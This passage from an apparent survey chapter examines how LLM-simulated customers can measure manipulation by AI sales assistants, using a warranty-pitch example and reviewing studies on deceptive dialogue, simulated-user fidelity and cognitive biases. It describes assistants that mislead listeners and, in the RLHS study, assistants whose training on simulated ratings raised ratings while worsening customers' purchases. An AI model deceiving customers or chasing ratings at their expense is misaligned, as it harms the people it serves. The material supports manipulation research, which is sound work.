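| Item the user picks | A reply or a decision | "ok, add it" |
| Preference vector | Beliefs and wants | How likely a breakage is, and what protection is worth |
| Rules by which the hidden state changes | What the language model makes of a longer transcript | The effect of the remark on Daniel's worry |
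| Random recommender | A neutral conversation | Repair costs, breakage rates and terms, with no urging |
| Engagement score | A sale or a rating | The warranty in the basket |

Unlike a slate, a message can contain claims, which may be false. The user's latent state therefore has to include beliefs about the world, such as how often screens break, as well as the tastes represented in the recommender formalism.

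A neutral conversation is harder to produce than a random feed. A program can draw videos at random without anyone deciding what is neutral, but random sentences would be gibberish, so someone has to write the neutral assistant's instructions and decide which facts it mentions. If it gives the price of a new screen but not the share of laptops that ever need one, it will push customers in the same direction as the sales assistant, and the measured shift will be smaller.

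Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, wrote out the listener's side of such a conversation. In one of their settings, language models play the seller and the buyer of a house. The buyer has a belief $b^t(s)$, the probability at step $t$ that the house is in state $s$ (that it has a garage, say). The buyer also has a set of possible actions and a reward that depends on both the action and the true state. A message $a$ from the seller changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

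$$b^{t+1}(s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, b^t(s)$$

Here $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the buyer assigns to the seller writing $a$ if $s$ is true. The buyer is naive and assumes the seller describes any feature it mentions accurately with probability $1-\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the buyer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a garage. After reading that there is one, the buyer raises this to 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79 percent, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

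The assumption that the buyer updates beliefs by Bayes' rule is an idealisation. In the experiments, a prompted language model writes the buyer's replies, and after each seller message, a separate query to a language model returns the buyer's current beliefs. Those answers need not follow this rule.

### What the model has to supply

A simulated user must reply at every turn, and the designer usually also wants a report of its state. At the end, the user may also make a decision and give a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps these outputs separate. Its simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, talks to a shopping assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see a table of prices and features. After the conversation, the customer reasons in writing, then picks one of the three products or none, according to the probabilities it gives to the four answers. It also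 rates the service from 1 to 5.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase separately from the simulated customer's rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and a product that lacks the feature the customer needs scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price that would have met the need divided by the price paid, so paying 800 euros when 600 would have been enough scores 0.75. When they trained assistants on the simulated customer's immediate feedback, the ratings rose and the purchase scores fell. A high rating from a simulated customer is therefore poor evidence that the conversation served the customer.

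In the recommender formalism, the designer wrote down the choice model and could infer preferences from clicks. With the simulated customer, we can still read the probability of each of the four answers, but the network computes it from the transcript without an intermediate step that anyone could label as a preference. Carroll and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for recommenders, predicting behaviour and defining the measures on behaviour alone, but noted that this would lose the latent structure of preferences.

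A designer can ask the simulated user to state its beliefs, in an attempt to recover the link between belief and decision. But the statement is only more text from the same network, and no rule ties it to the decision. A simulated Daniel could say the warranty has a 0.4 chance of being worthwhile and still buy it every time. The designer can check for this by running the conversation repeatedly and seeing whether the stated belief predicts the purchase. Another option is to keep the beliefs outside the language model, for example in a Bayesian network (a graph of linked probabilities).

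A simulated user has one advantage over a person. Asking Daniel how worried he is about his screen may worry him, but a designer can copy the simulated user's transcript, ask the copy the question and then discard it. Questions about future actions need care, though. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models learn from what people write, and that people often write about intentions they never carry out. It suggests moving the imagined time forward and asking the simulated person what they have just done.

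### The warranty in numbers

Suppose a designer writes a short persona for Daniel and runs each conversation many times. In this invented example, the simulated Daniel puts the chance that the warranty is worth buying at 0.30 before anyone mentions it. His average estimate is 0.60 after the sales talk and 0.40 after a conversation with a neutral assistant.

$$\text{induced shift} = 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$$

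The full rise of 0.30 would overstate what the sales talk did, because plain information alone raised the belief by 0.10.

Abdulhai and colleagues instead measure what they call belief misalignment, the distance between the listener's beliefs and the true facts. They prefer it to an earlier measure that added up the changes in belief from turn to turn, because that measure could not distinguish learning from being misled. If the warranty is not worth buying for Daniel, the correct belief is 0, so the sales talk leaves him 0.60 from the truth and the neutral conversation 0.40. If Ruth, who breaks laptops, has the same three figures, her correct belief is 1, so the sales talk leaves her 0.40 from the truth and the neutral conversation 0.60. The induced shift is 0.20 for both customers, but the sales talk misled Daniel and brought Ruth closer to the truth.

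A definition of manipulation needs this distinction, but drawing it requires the designer to know the right answer. That is easy for a garage, but whether a warranty is worth buying depends on what the customer wants, so the designer again has to separate the customer's wants from their mistakes.

People's beliefs do move by roughly this much. In the experiments behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people asked a chatbot for everyday advice and reported a belief before and after the conversation, which was manipulative in some conditions and not in others. Counting moves in both directions, beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o as the chatbot and 15.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are moves from the starting point, so on a hundred-point scale they correspond to the 30 and 10 points in Daniel's case, not to the 20-point difference between them. People also varied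 a great deal, with standard deviations of 22.4 and 21.0. If simulated conversations vary as much, a designer who runs 100 in each condition will know the shift of 0.20 only to within about 0.06 either way.

### The same customer twice

The subtraction assumes that the same Daniel took part in both conversations. This was true in the recommender experiments because the program stored each artificial user's preferences and could start the same user again under a different recommender. A simulated user built from a language model is only a short description and a transcript, and the model infers the rest of the person from them.

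In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may write the man as a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Language models learn mostly from records of what happened to people, and in those records what a person is like affects the conversations they have. The model therefore treats the coach's words as evidence about the man. Similarly, if an assistant talks about broken screens, the model may write the customer as someone who has broken a few screens.

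Lin and colleagues write $L$ for the traits in the persona, $X$ for everything about the person, $A$ for the conversation and $Y$ for the outcome. The simulation then yields

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, L] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A=a, L)\, dX$$

In a randomised experiment, the last factor would be $P(X \mid L)$, because the mix of people would be the same whichever conversation they had. The mix in the simulation depends on the conversation, so it resembles an observational study in which the groups differed before treatment.

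The warranty figures show how much this can matter. Each conversation leads the model to portray a particular customer, and the table gives that customer's average belief after the conversation.

| | Customer implied by the sales talk | Customer implied by the neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|
| After the sales talk | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| After the neutral conversation | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The designer sees only the 0.60 and the 0.40, an apparent shift of 0.20. But the sales talk raises the left-hand customer's belief by 0.14 and the right-hand customer's by 0.12, an average of 0.13. The remaining 0.07 comes from the difference between the two customers, which Lin and colleagues call selection bias. This bias can also make the measured shift too small, for example if a pushy message leads the model to portray a wary customer. A manipulative assistant could then look harmless.

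Nobody can fill in the other two cells, but it is possible to detect when the two conditions simulate different people. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about things the conversation cannot have changed, such as race, citizenship or political party, which they call negative controls. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the people differ. They measure the gap with the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between the shares of yes answers. If 50 percent of simulated Daniels report an earlier broken laptop after the sales talk and 20 percent after the neutral conversation, the distance is 0.30.

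Lin and colleagues ran the test on six language models. In one setting, the simulated user read a slanted statement about immigration before answering a survey question. In two others, it asked an assistant for a book or a film, the assistant praised or disparaged a particular title over several turns, and the user then said how likely it was to read or watch that title. These two settings are close to the warranty case. They tested most models on 100 personas with 30 trials each. The negative controls shifted substantially across models and datasets, although some difference is bound to appear by chance in samples of this size. In the film setting, the two models they expected to be weakest at inferring a person from context drifted very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that better inference brings more drift, so stronger models alone would not solve the problem.

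The proposed remedy is to specify the simulated user in more detail. After each conversation, the experimenters ask the simulated user for further details, pool the answers from both conditions, draw one set at random and add it to the persona for both. They repeat this until the negative controls agree closely enough. For many models the gap shrank, and the measured effect of the assistant's slant changed over the first few rounds and then settled. For some, notably GPT-OSS-20B, the gap hardly changed. In the survey, adding general facts such as income and education at first made several models worse, and most of the improvement came from questions related to the topic.

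Lin and colleagues note that a settled figure may still be biased, since some part of the person always stays unspecified. Choosing a control question is also difficult. Questions about race may miss the drift that matters in a shop. A question about past breakages would catch it, but a sales talk might also lead a real customer to remember an accident, so a difference in the answers could come from either drift or a prompted memory.

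The remedy creates another problem for the study of manipulation. In the book and film settings, the details Lin and colleagues added included how easily the user is influenced by others' opinions. Fixing this for both runs makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the designer has partly decided in advance how much the assistant will influence Daniel.

Kang and colleagues do not consider the drift an error in the model, because a few traits fit many people and two runs from the same short description naturally produce different ones. They recommend long narrative backstories, which keep the model playing approximately one person. A designer could also let both runs share the opening of the conversation and split them only at the message under study. Daniel's earlier replies would then be identical in both, but the comparison would measure only that message's influence, not the whole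 conversation's.

### Assistants told to play customers

The easiest way to simulate a user is to give an ordinary chatbot model an instruction such as "you are a 34-year-old man buying a laptop", which requires no training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared messages from several such models with those from real users and from UserLM-8b, a model they had trained to simulate users. They prompted the chatbot models to spread their request over several turns, keep it short and make an occasional typing error.

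| Measure | GPT-4o told to play a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages (%) | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the stated goal (%) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Likelihood of human authorship, by an AI-text detector (%) | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (score out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
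| Keeping to the original request (%) | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

To test whether the simulated user stayed in its role, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually gave one. To test whether the simulated user kept to its request, the user asked who sang a certain song, and the assistant suggested exploring unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o went along with the change of subject in 29 percent of cases.

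These failures follow from training chatbots to give complete, well-organised answers, go along with the other party's suggestions and continue for as long as the other party wants. Customers have their own purposes, often leave out much of the relevant information, may not know the answer to a question and leave when bored. Naous and colleagues describe the user as the pilot of the conversation, who needs to be somewhat stubborn. Training also gives an assistant one consistent voice, unlike the varied voices of customers.

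The results of Naous and colleagues show that a more capable assistant is not reliably a better simulated user. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures and better on the other three. Their summary, "better assistants yield worse simulators", overstates this result.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, tested newer models on about 1,000 real conversations between users and chatbots, covering 16 subjects from travel to mental health. They extracted the task from each conversation, gave it to seven simulated users and compared the results. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when given a general instruction to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. The prompted models also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves. Liu and colleagues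 conclude that these simulated users are easier to talk to than real ones, so tests that use them may make the chatbot look better than it is.

The more specific personas made the simulated users less realistic in one respect, how often they mention personal matters such as their age, health or relationships. On this measure, GPT-5.2's total variation distance from real users, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 58.0 with the general instruction to 91.5 with the specific persona. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. The models seem to repeat what the prompt tells them. This is a problem for the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, because each detail that makes the two Daniels more alike is also something the model may reveal to the shop assistant. The real Daniel typed that warranties are usually a waste of money. His simulated double might well begin by explaining that he keeps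 his laptop on a desk and is anxious about costs, which would give the assistant information that the real Daniel withheld.

### A model trained on users' own turns

UserLM-8b starts from Llama3-8b-Base, a pretrained model that has not been trained as an assistant. Naous and colleagues trained it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which had 343,951 conversations after they removed duplicates. GPT-4o wrote a one-line summary of what each user wanted, without the details. The model learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, rather than the assistant's reply as in assistant training. It also learned when to end the conversation.

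Perplexity measures how well a model predicts users' messages. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On messages from WildChat users whom UserLM-8b had not seen in training, it scored 4.3, while Llama3-8b-Instruct, the assistant version of the same model, scored 21.4. On PRISM, another collection of conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.4 and Llama3-8b-Instruct scored 36.3.

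When GPT-4o helped simulated users with mathematics and programming tasks, it succeeded 74.6 percent of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but they give no result for real people on the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the task far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8 percent against 1.1 percent), which may explain part of the difference.

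In an independent test by Liu and colleagues, UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, including the kinds of request and feedback. UserLM had some built-in advantage, since it was trained on WildChat and part of their real data came from there too. Its messages had a less varied vocabulary than real ones and totalled only 90 words per conversation, partly because the recommended settings reject any message longer than 25 words. It also failed to reproduce differences between topics, such as real users' greater sadness when writing songs and poems.

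For Daniel's case, the more serious limitation is that the data come from WildChat, where people mostly want a chatbot to do something for them. Few of those conversations can resemble a sale that the other party is pushing. UserLM-8b takes a goal as input but no personality or beliefs, so it could simulate someone buying a laptop but could distinguish Daniel from Ruth only by that goal. It also scores high for keeping to a request, but there is no human score for comparison. Real people do get diverted, so a simulated user who never does would be a poor way to measure influence.

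### Training a customer to resist

*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, builds a simulated user for conversations that the business starts, which are closer to the warranty pitch. Each simulated user has a fixed profile (background, personality, way of speaking) and a changing one (its goals for the conversation and its current levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation). A language model wrote the 90,000 profiles from preference data about Reddit users.

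Before each reply, the model writes out its reasoning. It identifies the agent's goal, reviews its own concerns, plans a next step, updates the four levels and adjusts its tone. This restores a kind of visible latent state, because a designer can read the values for trust and patience, but the rule that connects those values to the reply remains hidden inside the network.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on generated conversations that included such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards. Some check the format, and others score how consistent the reply is with the profile, how good the reasoning is, whether the reply carries out the plan, and how well the user spots a trap and counterattacks. The test set included 220 cases in which the agent used one of 11 kinds of aggressive persuasion, such as false urgency or an appeal to money already spent.

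The general-purpose model Qwen3-32B had a robustness score of 66.4 when it replied directly and 12.3 when it reasoned first (lower is better). The trained 32-billion-parameter version of UserLM-R1 scored 4.5, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, at 4.1. UserLM-R1's overall score for single turns was 76.6, against 60.2 for the best competitor, but over whole conversations it only matched DeepSeek-R1 (73.5 against 73.6).

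None of these numbers compares the simulated users with people. The training penalizes giving in, which makes sense for a company that wants its sales agents to practice on tough customers. A definition of manipulation needs a simulated Daniel who gives in about as often as Daniel does, because a manipulative assistant would pass if it were tested on a customer trained to see through false urgency. The difference between replying directly and reasoning first also shows that a designer can change how much a simulated user resists through a setting that has nothing to do with Daniel.

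### Models that never became assistants

Kang and colleagues argue that the best simulated user is a pretrained model left as it is. Such a model has learned to continue text by a huge number of authors, so they describe it as a mixture of personas:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $u$ is the next message, $c$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is the writer's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The model in effect draws a plausible speaker and then a message from that speaker. A longer or more revealing context narrows the range of speakers. Training a model as an assistant reduces most of this range to one personality.

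A language model can take the user's place without further training. It receives the dialogue as plain text and continues it. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations. For three of these (Reddit discussions and two sets of chatbot conversations), they used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two sets of texts resemble each other as a whole. The larger pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the assistant versions scored much lower.

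In a travel-planning task where the user had a list of private preferences, people expressed 0.9 preferences per message, the pretrained models 0.9 to 1.2, and the assistant versions 2.8 to 6.6. When the other party greeted the user and asked how they were, the person and the pretrained model said they were fine, while the assistant version went straight to outdoor seating and COVID precautions.

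Kang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Naous and colleagues, who found that the plain pretrained Llama3-8b predicted WildChat users' messages worse than its assistant version did (a perplexity of 48.1 against 21.4). One possible explanation is that Kang and colleagues always gave the model at least one earlier turn from each side, while Naous and colleagues also tested opening messages, where a pretrained model has little evidence of who is speaking. If so, a pretrained model would simulate Daniel poorly at the start of the conversation and better later.

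Pretrained models also drift off topic and can lose track of a person's aims over a long conversation. To limit this, Kang and colleagues pair a pretrained model with an assistant model, a setup they call a tandem. The pretrained model drafts several replies and the assistant model selects one without rewriting it. The tandem kept nearly the same MAUVE scores and followed the order of moves in real conversations more closely than either kind of model alone. But the assistant model now chooses among Daniel's possible replies, and a preference for sensible ones could filter out those in which he is flustered.

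Ignorance is still hard to simulate with both kinds of model. Ruth bought the warranty because she did not know what a new screen costs, but a language model has read many repair price lists. Kang and colleagues report that it is hard to make models "unknow" things to suit a persona. They are exploring a supervisor that would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and let the simulated user rely on it only that often. To apply this to the warranty, someone would have to estimate the probability that Ruth knows the price of a screen.

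## Whether simulated users show human cognitive biases

A simulated Daniel who knows no more about laptops than the real one may still reason differently. If a vivid loss or a deadline would sway the real Daniel but not the simulated one, the measured shift will be too small. If the simulated Daniel has biases that the real one lacks, the manipulation penalty will apply to the wrong messages. For example, he might choose whatever the assistant lists first, which would make an honest price list look manipulative.

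Some evidence suggests that chatbots can exploit people's biases. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks each, with chatbot replies that were either neutral or appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, appeals to authority averaged 0.58, appeals to urgency 0.53 and neutral replies 0.22. The researchers devised the scale themselves and the sample is small, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

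### Repetition and populist news

People rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. Psychologists first demonstrated this "illusory truth effect" in 1977. It is a good test for a simulated user because repeating a statement gives no reason to believe it. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on 1,000 people in Britain and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of OpenAI's GPT-3. Participants rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a scale from 1 to 6. They then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so its second prompt included a list of its earlier ratings.

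Earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating by 0.26 points among people (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and by 0.54 points among participants simulated with GPT-3 (0.22 to 0.95). These intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-3 exaggerates the effect. The two groups showed closely matching patterns of effects. In both, the rise was smaller for statements that already seemed true and disappeared if participants had rated the statement's truth the first time. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance showed no similar rise in either group.

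GPT-3's ratings matched people's less well on individual statements. They scattered more widely around the trend, and a few were far off. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0. This matters for a manipulation penalty because the penalty applies to particular messages, and a user model that is right on average over a hundred statements can be badly wrong about the one the shop assistant uses.

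In the second part of the study, Griffin and colleagues simulated an earlier experiment on 7,286 people in 15 countries. Participants had read a news story about falling purchasing power that either was neutral or blamed politicians, immigrants or both. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the story and how willing they were to act on it.

| | People | GPT-3 (2,153 simulated participants) |
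|---|---|---|
| Effect of blaming politicians on agreement | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Effect of blaming immigrants on agreement | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Effect of blaming immigrants on willingness to act | −0.24 | −1.09 |
| Standard deviation of agreement | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation of willingness to act | 1.76 | 0.82 |

Blaming immigrants made the story less persuasive, contrary to what the original researchers had expected. GPT-3 reproduced this result, but its effects were four to eight times too large. Human participants who felt economically, socially and politically vulnerable also became somewhat more willing to act when the story blamed someone, but vulnerable simulated participants did not. A simulated user with this fault would show that a message works, but not which people it works on.

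### Users who are too rational

A standard test of rationality asks people to choose between gambles, such as a certain 4 dollars or a 50% chance of 10 dollars. By the simplest standard, the rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, which here is the 50% chance, worth 5 dollars on average. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

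When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices was only 0.61. Telling the model to make the choices itself, as a simulated user would, gave a similar result (a correlation of 0.90 with the rational choice).

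Without written reasoning, GPT-4o was no longer too rational, but its choices also became less like people's. Their correlation with the rational choice fell to 0.28 and with people's choices to 0.48. The researchers fitted 18 models of behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo's answers and concluded that it sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when they asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

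People who read the simulated conversations and judge whether they seem human may not catch such errors. In their second experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues compared what models and people infer about someone's preferences from that person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Earlier psychological research had found that people expect others to be more rational than they really are. Human judges therefore share the model's mistake, and they may find a simulated Daniel who calmly works out the odds entirely believable.

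Models' excess rationality seems to depend on the kind of question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests four families of models on classic psychology questions, comparing older with newer versions and smaller with larger ones. Six questions concern preferences, and ten concern beliefs, such as forecasts and probabilities. In one pair of preference questions, participants first receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. They then receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same, but most people take the sure gain in the first question and gamble in the second.

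Larger and newer models answered preference questions more like humans and belief questions more rationally. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. These results suggest that a simulated Daniel built from a large model would fear the loss of a screen much as a person does but estimate the odds of breaking one far better, so he might resist the sales talk.

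These counts come from a few famous questions put to models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems. A broader benchmark, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), also found high overall rationality, most evident in larger models.

### Users who give way too easily

Other experiments have found the opposite fault. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that psychologists designed for people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes with hidden contents and spends points to look inside. They then added nudges, which change how the game presents the options but leave the player free to choose any of them.

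When the game offered one basket as the default, the probability of choosing it rose from 0.51 to 0.88 for people and from 0.33 to 0.99 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The induced shifts were therefore 0.37 for people and 0.66 for the model. Without a default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini behaved roughly like people, but when there was one they chose it every time.

Taking the default was reasonable, though, because it was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People earned about 175 points when a default was offered and 161 when it wasn't, and GPT-4o, which always took it, earned about 180. The models' responses to suggestions are better evidence of exaggerated bias. When the game recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start, people took it 37 percent of the time and the models took it between 62 and 99 percent of the time. When the suggestion came after the player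 had chosen, models often switched from a better basket to a worse one.

The models erred in both directions, so no single correction would fix the errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted late suggestions less than half as often as people did (13 and 15 percent against 34). Showing the models examples of human play brought some of their behaviour closer to people's, but they remained too sensitive to the nudges. The models had no instructions to act as a particular person, so a simulated customer with a detailed persona might behave differently.

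Models can also overreact to what other people have chosen. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this choice reveals nothing about which currency people like. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. A simulated customer that did this could treat "most buyers add the warranty" as a reason to buy even when the sentence carries no useful information.

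### Biases learned from textbooks

A language model may also show a human bias because its training data describes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by varying whether the prompt named the psychological experiment or presented the task as routine, and whether the task was the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of people go along with them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so unless the prompt named the experiment. When it was named, the model conformed in 83.3 percent of cases on the textbook task and 39.2 percent on an invented one. In some replies it gave the right answer and then overrode it to follow the group. Two Llama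 models almost never conformed under either prompt.

gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent. Naming the experiment strengthened the framing effect on invented tasks. Anchoring was absent when the model estimated facts it knew but almost complete when it estimated invented quantities. The anchoring on invented quantities may not be a bias, because the number in the question is the only evidence the model has about them.

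Bose is the sole author of this preprint, and four of the five experiments used only one model. Naming an experiment may also act as an instruction to conform, even if the model doesn't recall any results. The design still shows how to distinguish three ways a simulated user's biases can go wrong.

| Failure | Simulated user, textbook task | Simulated user, new task | People, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
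| Bias is absent | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| Bias is exaggerated | Large effect | Large effect | Smaller effect |
| Bias is recalled | Effect | Little or no effect | Effect |

The last column requires new data from people, because rewording a task can change people's answers too. Without that data, a researcher might conclude that the simulation failed when the reworded task no longer triggers the bias in people either.

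A further problem is that researchers disagree about how strong some biases are in humans, including loss aversion. They measure loss aversion as $\lambda$, the number of times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Suppose someone accepts an even bet to win 6 dollars or lose 4, but refuses when the possible loss is 5. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimate $\lambda$ as the average of 6/5 and 6/4, which is 1.35.

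They gave models the abstract of one of three reviews of the human evidence. One review put $\lambda$ at 1.96 and another at 1.31. The third, which Yechiam co-wrote, reanalysed the data behind the first and found only 1.07 for bets with gains and losses of equal size. The models' loss aversion followed the figure in the abstract they had read. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, so this is not very surprising, but it shows how readily a published bias can become the model's behaviour. The disagreement among the reviews also leaves a designer unsure whether a faithful simulated Daniel should weigh losses twice as heavily as gains or only slightly more.

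Recall of published studies doesn't seem to explain every match between model and human answers. *CogGym* (2026) tested models on a large set of published experiments and asked them to name the source papers. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26 percent of the time and open ones 0.11 percent, and recognising the source did not seem to affect how well a model's answers fitted human data. However, a model could know the usual result without being able to name the paper.

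*CogGym* also repeated 15 of its experiments with 521 new participants to estimate how closely a model could match human answers. The new participants' average answers explained 84 percent of the variation in the original averages, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent model, explained 62 percent.

### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Researchers can train a model on records of human behaviour instead of relying on a general model to have absorbed human biases. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *Centaur*. They described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and trained the model to predict those choices. The training added new parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

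They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person picked, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the chosen option.

Centaur also did better than Llama on new material. One test replaced the spaceships in a task from the training data with magic carpets, another added a third option to a task that had two, and the last used logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training. These results make it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised the wording of the experiments.

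Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than producing a whole sequence of human choices. For example, a person might choose between two slot machines for 50 rounds and switch to the other when the first stops paying. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right nearly every time, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch.

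Centaur was tested on a game in which the better of two machines was swapped halfway through. In some runs it never adapted, and the original Llama switched in a more human way even though it was worse at prediction. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. It also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning.

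The slot machine result is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the other two, because its comparison data came from a simple learning formula rather than from people. The result for the second game is more troubling, because that game was in Centaur's training data and Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored it much as people do. The two groups compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both tested laboratory tasks rather than conversations, but the objection applies directly to simulated users. A model simulating Daniel has to write every one of his turns, and an unlikely reply early on becomes part of the conversation it then responds to.

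*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also criticised Centaur's ability to generalise. When the researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers no longer consistently matched people's, although Centaur and the original Llama did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, criticises Centaur on different grounds, for modelling behaviour but not the thinking behind it. This limitation could be acceptable for a penalty that needs only the size of an induced shift, but it is more serious for a definition that depends on whether influence bypassed someone's reasoning. *Toward an automated science of the mind* is more favourable, arguing that models like Centaur can stand in for participants, but only if researchers keep checking them against new human data.

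### One person across several tasks

A customer's survey answers give some indication of how they will behave in a shop. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether this holds for simulated people. They asked each one how much it liked something, such as a tax policy or a brand of cola, and how open it was to persuasion. They then paired simulated people for a conversation and had another language model score their final agreement from 1 to 5.

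Agreement between simulated partners looked broadly human, falling on average from 3.76 between partners with identical preferences to 1.90 between complete opposites, and more open pairs agreed more. Other results did not fit this pattern. Partners who both disliked a topic scored 2.6, while partners who both liked one scored 4.8, although a shared dislike should unite people about as well. Telling partners to hold a firm view made even opposed ones agree slightly more, and among the most opposed pairs, the least open agreed the most.

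Mooney and colleagues repeated the tests on nine open models, and no more than one passed each of the more detailed tests. All nine were small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the language model used to score agreement may have scored shared complaints as disputes. The tendency to drift towards agreement is still a problem for measuring manipulation. A simulated Daniel might call himself stubborn in a questionnaire and then give in to the sales assistant, and the shop would then attribute the shift to its assistant when it came from the simulation.

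A person's biases also change with circumstances. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examined how a demanding conversation affects people's later choices. Mental effort changed the strength of the framing effect, but more complicated earlier dialogue did not change people's preference for the status quo. Models instructed to act like humans mostly failed to reproduce these patterns. A simulated customer would need to handle this sort of interaction accurately, because customers often face a deadline after a long exchange of messages.

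### Less variety between people

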